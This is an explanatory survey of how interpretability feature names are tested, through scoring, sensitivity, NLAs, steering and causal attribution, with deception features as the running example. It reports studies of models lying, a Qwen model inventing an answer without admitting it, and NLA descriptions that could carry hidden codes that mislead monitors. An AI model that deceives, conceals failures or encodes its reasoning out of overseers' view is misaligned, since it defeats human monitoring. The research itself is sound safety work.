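1. Collect texts that activate the feature, divide them into four bands by how strongly they activate it, and take five from each band. The strongest texts alone might all be of one kind.
2. Show the 20 texts to a language model and ask what they have in common. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and took two more names per feature, written by other models, from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features.
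3. Give the name to a second model, the scorer, along with a mixture of texts that do and don't activate the feature.
4. Compare the scorer's predictions with the feature's real activity.

For the detection score, the scorer predicts which texts activate the feature. For the fuzz score, it is given texts with some words marked and predicts whether the feature is active on the marked words. The embedding score replaces the scorer with a measure of how similar each text is to the name, and is given as an AUROC. Guessing gives about 0.5 on all three. The name "legal documents" could have a high detection score but a low fuzz score if the feature responds only to the word "hereby".

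### A detection score on ten snippets

This example uses an invented feature that is active when a seller gives a customer a false assurance. The table shows ten snippets and the scorer's answers for four possible names.

| Snippet | Feature | "False assurances by a seller" | "Selling" | "False claims about cars" | "Truthful assurances by a seller" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The brakes are new," the dealer said. | active | yes | yes | yes | yes |
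| "This car has had one owner," he told them. | active | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "We rebuilt the engine last year," she wrote. | active | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "It has never been in a crash," he promised. | active | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "The roof doesn't leak," the estate agent said. | active | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Whisk the eggs until pale. | inactive | no | no | no | no |
| The river rises in the Alps. | inactive | no | no | no | no |
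| The match ended 2–2. | inactive | no | no | no | no |
| Expect rain by evening. | inactive | no | no | no | no |
| The function returns a list. | inactive | no | no | no | no |
| **Score** | | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |

The snippets are too short to show that the assurances are false, so the scorer can judge each snippet only by its topic. The opposite name gets a perfect score because none of the inactive snippets involves an honest seller.

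The next test uses longer texts, in which a reader can tell what is true. The texts that don't activate the feature are chosen to resemble those that do. The table below gives the number of correct predictions.

| Texts | Feature | "False assurances by a seller" | "Selling" | "False claims about cars" | "Truthful assurances by a seller" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false assurance about a car | active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
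| 4 false assurances about other goods | active | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 true assurances by sellers | inactive | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 price list | inactive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 child lying to a teacher | inactive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | 10/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |

The score for the opposite name falls well below chance, as it should for an inversion.

Ten snippets per feature are also too few to test the names in a whole dictionary. A scorer that tossed a coin for each snippet would get at least nine right with probability 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. If all the names in a dictionary of 16,384 features were meaningless, about 176 would score 9/10 or better.

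### Texts that fit the name but don't activate the feature

The usual test uses texts on which the feature is active and random texts on which it is inactive, so it rarely includes a text that the feature should have responded to but didn't. Suppose one text in 1,000 is deceptive and a feature named "deception" is active on only a fifth of these. The chance that five random inactive texts include a deceptive one is about $5 \times 0.0008 = 0.4\%$. The name will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, even though the feature misses 80% of deceptive texts.

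Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such misses directly. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, without the feature's name, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They tested an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features whose names scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

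The new texts might have been poor imitations, so people compared 62 of the failures with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature.

Only 6% of the well-named features missed half or more of the new texts, so most of these names pass this test. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four-fifths of the sampled features, which were too rare or didn't respond to shortened texts. A feature for deception could easily be among them. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, which fits the absorption described in the previous section.

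### Many features with the same name

A name can also describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had named by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 different names, and 82.1% of the features shared a name with at least one other. They gave the name "plural nouns" to 101 features across 18 layers.

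McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking one feature out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n$ features share its name, someone who knows the name still needs $\log_2 n$ bits to pick it out. If four of eight features share a name and the other four have unique names, the average still needed is $\tfrac{4}{8} \times \log_2 4 = 1$ bit out of 3. In the real set it was 2.85 bits out of 9.5, so a typical name narrows the choice to about seven features.

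This doesn't affect the detection score, which compares a name with the activity of only one feature at a time. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which compares each feature with its neighbours, the other features that are active on many of the same texts. The scorer gets one text that activates only the first feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the one that better fits the first feature's name. The name "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another plural-noun feature. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, McCann estimates that the discrimination score takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score.

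The 82.1% figure may not apply to other dictionaries, because the experts had named many features with closely related grammatical roles. Features can share a name without harm if people also cite each feature's number and layer. The risk is greater when someone searches a dictionary for "deception", finds one feature, and assumes it is the only one.

### The same sentence in another script

Serbian has two alphabets, so a sentence can change script without changing its words. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used this to test Neuronpedia's names for features of Gemma-3-27B. Karne tested only features whose names described content, and only on sentences where they were active for both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, then checked whether they were also active on other versions of those sentences.

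| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, a feature named "political leaders" was active on a sentence about a leader named Hu when it was written in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

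Choosing features that already worked in English and Russian favours those languages, so the gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller for features in general. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. A fixed rule converts one to the other without loss, yet features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at layer 53. Karne suggests that the cause is how little Cyrillic Serbian the model saw in training. The study read each feature only at the last token of a sentence. A related feature may have been active instead, but that would be little help to a monitor that watches only the named feature.

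### "Reasoning" features that respond to words

A feature may also be active on text that doesn't fit its label. Researchers often look for "reasoning" features by comparing activity on worked solutions with activity on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain more phrases like "let's break this down", so a feature that responds only to such phrases would pass the comparison.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. In its model, an activation contains one cue that is the same in every worked solution, plus the reasoning itself, which varies between solutions and so spreads over many directions. When the columns of $W$ are at right angles and have length one, minimising $\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$ reduces every strength by $\lambda/2$, and sets any strength smaller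 than that to zero. Suppose the cue has strength 1 and the reasoning has strength 0.1 in each of 100 directions, so that both have a squared length of 1. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.85 and the reasoning disappears.

Ma and colleagues tested real SAEs across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated worked solutions from web text. They then found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of those tokens into web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active.

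That range includes small effects and uses each feature's strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. Still, 23% to 66% of the "reasoning" features in the main experiments showed a large effect from a handful of tokens, meaning a shift of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

For 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words, a language model proposed what each one detected and tried to generate counterexamples to the name "reasoning". It wrote texts that had the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and reworded real solutions to remove the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half its original maximum, and a reworded solution counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

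The standard is strict because the search ran for up to ten rounds and needed only about three counterexamples of each kind. Many useful features would probably fail such a search too. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case no single feature should be called a reasoning feature. Their method is still a good way to find what a name leaves out, because each counterexample shows how to correct the name.

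### Human judgement as an anchor

If scores from language models can mislead, people have to check some of the names. Kim and colleagues built a tool for this and tested it with three interpretability researchers. Each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories: well explained, incompletely named in either of two ways, lacking a clear pattern, or arbitrarily split from another feature. In one such split, a feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

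The researchers inspected only about a hundred features each, and a classifier extended their judgements to the other 16,000 or so. By this count, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained, and most of the rest had no clear pattern. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the classifier's judgements agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the tool's developers made with help from a language model.

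A rule that applied fixed thresholds, mainly to the automatic scores, had an agreement of 0.36 with the reference set, averaged over the five categories on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was about 0.4 for each researcher and 0.62 for all three together. The rule classified 58% of the features that had no clear pattern as "well explained". One researcher tended to read the proposed names before the texts and later reversed three judgements as a result, so it is better to read the texts first.

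Annotations that people made for other purposes are a stronger anchor, because they exist before anyone names a feature. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used such annotations for image models, including photographs of birds labeled with attributes such as a striped belly. For each attribute, they looked for a group of features that together covered the images with that attribute. If ten birds have striped bellies, one feature might be active on six of them and another on three of the remaining four. Together they cover nine, so a concept split between features doesn't count as missing.

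They then made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, for example by changing a solid belly to a striped one. Let $z$ be 1 if any feature in the group is active and 0 otherwise. The response to adding the attribute is

$$\delta = z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}.$$

If the group switches on in seven of ten pairs, switches off in one and stays the same in two, the average response is $(7 - 1)/10 = 0.6$. An average near zero would suggest the features track something that merely accompanies stripes, and a clearly negative one would mean the name is backwards.

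The benchmark therefore tests sign, which a detection score on random texts does not. In Klotz and colleagues' comparison, only their two measures reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Auto-interpretation scores barely separated trained dictionaries from the partly random ones described in the previous section. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to the changed images, and Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. The benchmark covers only attributes that people thought to annotate. A version for deception in text would need pairs of texts that differ only in deception.

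### Describing a whole activation in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary language, without a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.

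Training rewards accurate rebuilding. The measure is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activation}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}},$$

which is 1 for perfect rebuilding and 0 for always guessing the mean. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Nothing in this objective requires words to have their usual meanings. Let $V(h)$ be the text for activation $h$, and $R(z)$ the activation rebuilt from text $z$. Let $s$ be an operation that swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" wherever they occur. Now make a second pair of models, with $V'(h) = s(V(h))$ and $R'(z) = R(s(z))$. Swapping twice restores the original text, so

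$$R'(V'(h)) = R(s(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).$$

The new pair rebuilds every activation exactly as well as the old one but describes honest statements as deceptive, which is another form of the sign ambiguity in CCS.

The main safeguard is that, before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues teach both models from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about ordinary texts. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far in its choice of words. Completely swapping "honest" and "deceptive" would incur this penalty, and the partial swaps along the way would probably make reconstruction of the activation worse.

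The starting point seems to matter, since in early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE rose. But Claude wrote the summaries without seeing the activations, so they anchor words only to what it could infer from a text. If the verbalizer writes that a model knows its answer is false, the summaries don't establish that those words match such a state.

### Testing whether the words mean what they say

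Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by altering descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on particular words. If "deceptive" had come to mean "honest", replacing it with "dishonest" or a French equivalent should have made the reconstruction worse. The test could still miss a swapped meaning if the reconstructor had also applied it to synonyms, or if it affected only a small part of the description.

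*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) instead tested specific claims, replacing them one at a time with false alternatives in explanations from an NLA released for Qwen-2.5-7B. The rebuilt activations scored 0.84 overall, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim made them noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses many real effects (in a control, it detected a known topic only 28% of the time), so 2% is a lower bound. The result still suggests that the score depends mostly on the general subject of a text and is little help in deciding whether to believe a particular detail.

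Dingeto did find private codes in small artificial models, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. He exposed the codes by using a second reconstructor that had not been trained on the verbalizer's output. With this reconstructor, the share of coded statements that mattered for rebuilding the activation fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. An independent reconstructor is therefore a better test for swapped words than paraphrasing, since it can't have learned the verbalizer's conventions. Dingeto attributes the weak details in the Qwen NLA mostly to information missing from the activation rather than to codes.

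False details are common in the Claude NLAs too. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though rebuilding, as measured by the FVE, improved. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important findings by other methods.

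One such check tests polarity. Researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers, then asked it for an odd one, and it nearly always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. If the NLA had swapped the two words, the edit should have had the opposite effect. The result covers only this pair of words, and the model's original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the set-up.

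Hidden words provide another anchor. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on 12 models that had been separately trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. NLAs built for the original models stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. They can't have copied the word from the text, although they might have inferred it from the hints.

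Results on dishonesty are less settled. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes cases where a broken tool made an office task impossible and a Qwen model invented an answer without admitting it. A judge checked whether the NLA's text described the answer as fake. The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use them to compare types of NLA.

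A description can also identify an activation without explaining it, as a serial number identifies a car. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions could be used to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Choosing one of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, and a paragraph can contain far more than that and still be inaccurate. Simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

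Even so, NLAs can help an investigator decide what to test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an exercise in which an AI auditor looked for the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model, without access to the model's training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools. A false lead wastes some time in an investigation, but in a safety monitor it could cause a missed case or a false alarm.

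### A stricter way to test a name

A better procedure first sets aside some subjects and types of text that the namers won't see. Two models from different developers then name the feature separately. Each name should specify what the feature responds to, in which settings, and what its absence would look like. If one model writes "deception" and the other "sales talk", testing the feature on text from an honest salesman and a lying politician will help to decide between them. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than such a test, since they may share the same habits. The models that write and score names can mislead a reviewer, so a person should read some of the texts before seeing any name.

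A person should also decide which test texts fit the name, without looking at the feature's activity. The table gives invented results for a feature that both models named "deception", with 20 texts of each kind.

| Test texts | Should be active? | Active |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of sellers lying to customers | yes | 19 |
| Paraphrases of those examples | yes | 17 |
| The same examples in Spanish | yes | 11 |
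| Lies in politics and family life | yes | 3 |
| Honest assurances by sellers | no | 2 |
| Harmless texts containing the feature's strongest words | no | 4 |

The feature behaves as its name predicts on 84 of the 120 texts (70%), but it misses nearly all lies outside sales. A more accurate name would be "sellers lying to customers, less reliable in Spanish". The low count for honest sellers is evidence that the feature responds to lying rather than honesty. Random texts couldn't have provided this evidence.

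Twenty texts of a kind are enough to reveal large failures but not small ones. Even if a feature is active on all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 texts without a miss. Few people will do this for a whole dictionary, but it is reasonable for the handful of features a safety monitor would use.

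## Testing a name by changing the activations

If a feature named "deception" makes the model deceive, turning it up should make deceptive answers more common, and turning it down should make them rarer. The tests in the previous section only show when a feature is active, so they can't check this. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts that Heap and colleagues found features from language models with random weights looked about as interpretable as those from trained models.

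### Steering, ablation and patching

Let $d$ be a feature's direction, with length one, and $f$ its strength on the current token. Researchers change the activation $h$ in three main ways.

| Procedure | New activation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | $h + \varepsilon d$ | Adds a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ of the feature, or removes it if $\varepsilon$ is negative |
| Ablation | $h - f d$ | Removes whatever amount of the feature is present |
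| Patching | $h + (f_{\text{other}} - f)\,d$ | Replaces the feature's strength with its strength on another text |

For example, a researcher could take the activation of a "deception" feature from a run in which the model lies and patch it into a run in which the model answers honestly. If the feature makes the model lie, the model should now lie in the second run, and the reverse patch should make it answer honestly in the first.

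Any large enough change to the activations will alter a model's behaviour, so each procedure needs controls. The most important is a change of the same size in a random direction. If suppressing the "deception" feature cuts lies from 40% to 15% of answers, but suppressing random features by the same amount cuts them to 18%, the name explains almost none of the effect. Random features from the same dictionary are a stricter test than arbitrary directions, because they are more likely to affect the model. For ablation, they should also be active about as often as the named feature, since removing an inactive feature changes nothing. For patching, one good control is copying the feature from one lie to another, which should make little difference.

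A steering test also needs to subtract the direction. Suppose adding $d$ changes the rate of lying by $a$ percentage points and subtracting it changes the rate by $b$. Then $(a-b)/2$ is the part of the effect that depends on the sign, and $(a+b)/2$ is the part that comes from disturbing the model either way. If the changes are +10 and −20, the first part is 15 points and the second is −5.

Finally, the researcher should measure unrelated behaviour, such as arithmetic and grammar, to check that the model hasn't stopped lying only because it no longer writes coherent sentences.

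### Why observation can't determine an effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied the gap between observing features and changing them. In their opening example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. They selected and ranked 39 features by how their activity varies with the answer. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much.

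A small example shows why such rankings can fail. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the output of interest is 2 for the first and 6 for the second. The model could be computing $2x_1$, $2x_1 + 5x_2$ or $2x_1 - 5x_2$, since all three formulas fit both observations. Steering by one unit along (0, 1) would change the output by 0, +5 or −5, respectively. A correlation or a probe can't distinguish the formulas, because it uses only the two observations.

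More generally, ordinary texts show how the output varies only along the directions in which their activations vary, while steering usually pushes the activation in some other direction as well. Guo and colleagues prove that observations are then compatible with a steering effect of any size and either sign, unless something further restricts what the model could be computing. In their tests, a group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members and so covered at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside these directions, partly because the groups were small. Larger groups would cover more directions.

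### First-order attribution and the three gaps

Researchers with access to a model's weights don't have to rely on observation. They can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the planned change and averaging over prompts gives the first-order attribution,

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\right],$$

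where $F$ is the output and $\Delta(h)$ is the change to the activation. If the gradient is (2, −3) and the change is (0, 0.5), the predicted effect is −1.5. One backward pass through the model per prompt is enough to calculate this for every feature in the dictionary.

Guo and colleagues compare this with the change implied by a linear probe. The probe fits a line to the output against the feature's score across prompts, and its prediction is the slope times the average change. They show that the difference between the two predictions has exactly three sources, and give a toy example of each.

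| Source of the gap | Toy case | Probe | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature: the slope between prompts differs from the slope at each prompt (the "Stein residual") | $x$ is −1 or 1, the output is $x^3$, and steering adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable: something else varies with the feature in ordinary text but stays fixed under the intervention | $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the output is $x_2$, and steering adds 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
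| Edit-gradient covariance: the change is larger on prompts where the model is more or less sensitive | $x$ is 0 or 2, the output is $x^2/4$, and ablation removes $x$ | −0.5 | −1 |

The covariance case also shows a limit of attribution. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one prompt and leaves it at 0 on the other, so the true average effect is −0.5, which matches the probe's prediction. Attribution assumes the output keeps changing at its initial rate, which can be wrong for a large change, so its estimates need checking against real interventions.

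### How well the predictions worked

Guo and colleagues made these checks on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For features that the discovery method selected, the typical attribution was only 3% to 5% of the probe's slope. They also steered in small steps along the features with the largest probe slopes. The attribution had the right sign in all 380 combinations of feature and task. It stayed accurate for most features when the push was as large as the feature's maximum activation, but it was often badly wrong at five times that size.

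For ablations of single features with a nonzero effect, gradient predictions had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Changes implied by the probe had the right sign in 17% to 35%.

Reversing the probe's predictions wouldn't make them accurate, even though its result looks like an inversion. The probe read only the last token, where many features were inactive, so it often predicted no change. Guo and colleagues counted these predictions as misses. In a separate breakdown by feature and task, the probe's prediction had the opposite sign to the attribution in 11% to 24% of cases. Averaging the probe's readings over all tokens removed nearly all the predictions of no change, but the signs still disagreed in 16% to 54% of cases.

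The choice of method also affects which features a researcher selects. Sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. The attribution sets didn't clearly outperform sets from the discovery method in the opening example. These tests measured only how much the answer's probability changed, so a larger effect isn't necessarily the desired one.

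Failed or reversed steering doesn't count against a feature that people use only for detection. A barometer can predict rain even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. If a feature separates lies from honest answers in all the contexts where a monitor will run, failed steering is no reason to discard it. The monitor's sign depends on how the feature's score relates to labelled examples, so reversed steering is no reason to flip it.

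### Features that respond and features that produce

In *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguished input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the text it writes. They scored features for both roles and found that few scored highly on both. A feature that responds to descriptions of fraud may therefore do little to make a model commit fraud. Steering worked much better after they discarded features with little effect on the output.

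Even when a property has a clear direction, the best direction for reading it may differ from the best one for changing it. Schouten and Bloem explain this with geometry. Suppose truth has the direction (1, 0) and a confident tone has the direction (1, 1). An activation with an amount $s$ of truth and $k$ of confidence is then $(s+k,\ k)$. The probe (1, −1) reads truth perfectly, because

$$(s + k) - k = s.$$

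But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises truth by 2 and lowers confidence by 1. Adding (1, 0) changes only truth, although using (1, 0) as a probe would mix truth with confidence.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers should consider a feature's effects when naming it. One of their methods increases the feature's activation and lists the words that become more likely. Another, which takes less compute, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to convert its final activation into word scores. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix's weights for "lied" are (0.5, 1), the feature adds 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 to that word's score. Names based on outputs described a feature's effects better than names based on the texts that activate it, and combining both kinds of evidence worked best.

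This also gives evidence about sign, because reversing the direction would make the same words less likely. But making a word more likely is different from producing the behaviour it describes. For example, the word "lied" may appear in an honest confession but usually won't appear in a successful lie. To test a "deception" feature, researchers need to compare the model's statements with what the information available to it supports.

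### When steering works in reverse

Average effects can hide inputs on which steering does the opposite of what was intended. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors, which are directions computed from contrasting examples of a behaviour. The vectors' effects varied greatly between inputs, and on some inputs they pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. If steering raises a score by 2 on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other 30%, the average change is still +1.1. The share of inputs on which the score rose or fell is therefore worth reporting too.

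*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) tested features from transcoders, which are relatives of the SAE that imitate one part of a model's computation using sparse features. The researchers identified 112 "deception" features in Qwen3-4B by hand and steered the ten most frequent. Turning these down made every deceptive reply non-deceptive and left the honest replies honest. Turning them up made 21% of honest replies deceptive, but it also made 50% of deceptive replies honest.

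If deceptive and honest replies had been equally common at the start, turning up "deception" would have reduced the overall share of deceptive replies from 50% to about 36%. On the prompts that began with deceptive replies, the change splits into a directional part of 25 percentage points and a part common to both directions of −75 points. Most of the change there would therefore have come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

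That calculation probably makes the features look worse than they are. A set of replies that are all deceptive can only become less so, and some might have changed if the researchers had simply run the model again. An unsteered rerun and random features of the same size would show how much of the change comes from the features. (In a bluffing game called Secret Agenda, steering "deception" features failed to stop models from lying at all.)

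### A stress test on Llama 3.1

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's steering results on Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs. Some features worked as their names implied. Turning up a coffee feature in layer 18 changed the answer to "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

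Others were less predictable. Turning up a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 but hot tea at strengths 6 and 8, where the grammar was starting to fail. A feature named for pigeons changed a hummingbird into an American robin at every strength from 2 to 10.

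Steering also showed that one feature's name was wrong. The feature, in layer 29, was named "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". This effect matched the letters the feature was active on, but not its name.

Steering generally worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the model's behaviour chaotic, and in late layers it often had little effect. Ronge and colleagues present selected examples rather than success rates, and they sampled the model's text with some randomness. A small push in any direction might have turned baseball into soccer. Still, their examples show that testing a feature at a single strength or with a single prompt isn't enough to establish what it does. Ronge and colleagues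 also cite a warning from Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that a feature with a name related to discrimination may affect discrimination without raising or lowering it predictably.

### Formal tests and what they leave out

Researchers who watch results arrive and stop once they look convincing will find too many effects by chance. Two papers from 2026 address this with anytime-valid methods, whose error rates hold no matter when researchers check the results or stop. Khera's paper covers validating SAE features, and Asiaee's *Certified interventional fidelity* covers causal claims about a model's internals more broadly.

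A simple test of this kind works like a series of bets. On each new prompt, the researcher steers once with the named feature and once with a random feature of the same size, and bets that the named one will have the larger effect in the predicted direction. They start with one unit and stake half of their total each time, so a correct bet multiplies the total by 1.5 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.5. If the name is no better than chance, the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Eight correct bets in a row are enough to reach 20, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. With one wrong bet along the way, it takes ten correct ones.

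A significant result may still be misinterpreted. Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a feature in a Qwen model that distinguished familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.814. Steering that feature alone had no effect on whether the model declined to answer at the right times. Ablating 200 such features together had an effect four to eight standard deviations beyond that of random sets, which looked like success, but the ablation was making the model invent more answers. When Vicentino had a language model check the answers about familiar subjects, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

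### Suppressing "deception" and claims of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) report a result whose meaning depends heavily on the names of the features. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own act of focusing, then asked it to say honestly whether it was conscious. In each trial, they steered two to four SAE features with names related to deception or roleplay. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down, and in 16% of 50 trials with them turned up.

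Here is how the conclusion changes with the name.

| What the features stand for | What turning them down does | What the 96% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own deception or roleplay | Makes the model more candid | The model represents itself as conscious and plays a part when it denies this |
| A trained disclaimer about being an AI | Weakens a habit from training | The habit was blocking the claims, whose source remains unknown |
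| Caution about doubtful statements | Makes the model less careful | The model makes a claim it would otherwise avoid |
| A tendency to answer "no" | Makes "yes" more likely | The style of the answer has changed |

Berg and colleagues favour the interpretation that the features affect honesty, though they don't conclude that the model is conscious. They argue that if the claims were roleplay to please the user, turning up roleplay features should have made the claims more common. They also ran the same interventions on TruthfulQA, where the model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. The score was higher with the features turned down in 28 of 29 question categories.

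This is relevant evidence, but the paper reports neither the score without steering nor the effect of steering random features at the same strength. If the unsteered score was also 0.44, turning the features down did not make the model more truthful. If it was 0.60, both interventions made the model less truthful.

One of the feature names, which refers to maintaining a roleplay by concealing one's artificial nature, also fits the results badly. If the name is accurate, turning the feature up should make the model hide that it is a machine. Instead, it made denials of consciousness more common, and many of the denials that Berg and colleagues print stress that the speaker is a machine or a program.

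The disclaimer reading is plausible because developers train models to deny being conscious. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measures such denials across 115 models. Berg and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they merely weakened this training. Steering the same features didn't systematically make the model produce other content that training discourages, such as violent or sexual text. And when they used three other prompts that didn't ask the model to focus on itself, it never claimed experience in 20 trials per condition, whichever way they steered.

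The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a general increase in "yes" answers could appear specific to the self-focusing prompt. Suppose that turning the features down multiplies the odds of a "yes" by some factor, and turning them up divides the odds by the same factor. The "yes" rates were 96% with the features turned down and 16% with them turned up, or odds of 24 to 1 and about 0.19 to 1. These imply a factor of about 11 and an unsteered rate of 68%. If the unsteered rate with another prompt was 1 in 1,000, turning the features down would raise it only to 1.1%, and there would be an 80% chance of seeing no claims in twenty trials.

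Even if the name were correct, we still wouldn't know what the claims mean. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay. Suppressing deliberate pretence would not affect such imitation. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that this is what happens.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, read activations instead of changing them. They trained classifiers on questions with known answers, including cases where the model was told to answer "Yes" or "No" regardless of the truth. They then asked models with up to 120 billion parameters whether they were sentient. The models consistently denied it, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

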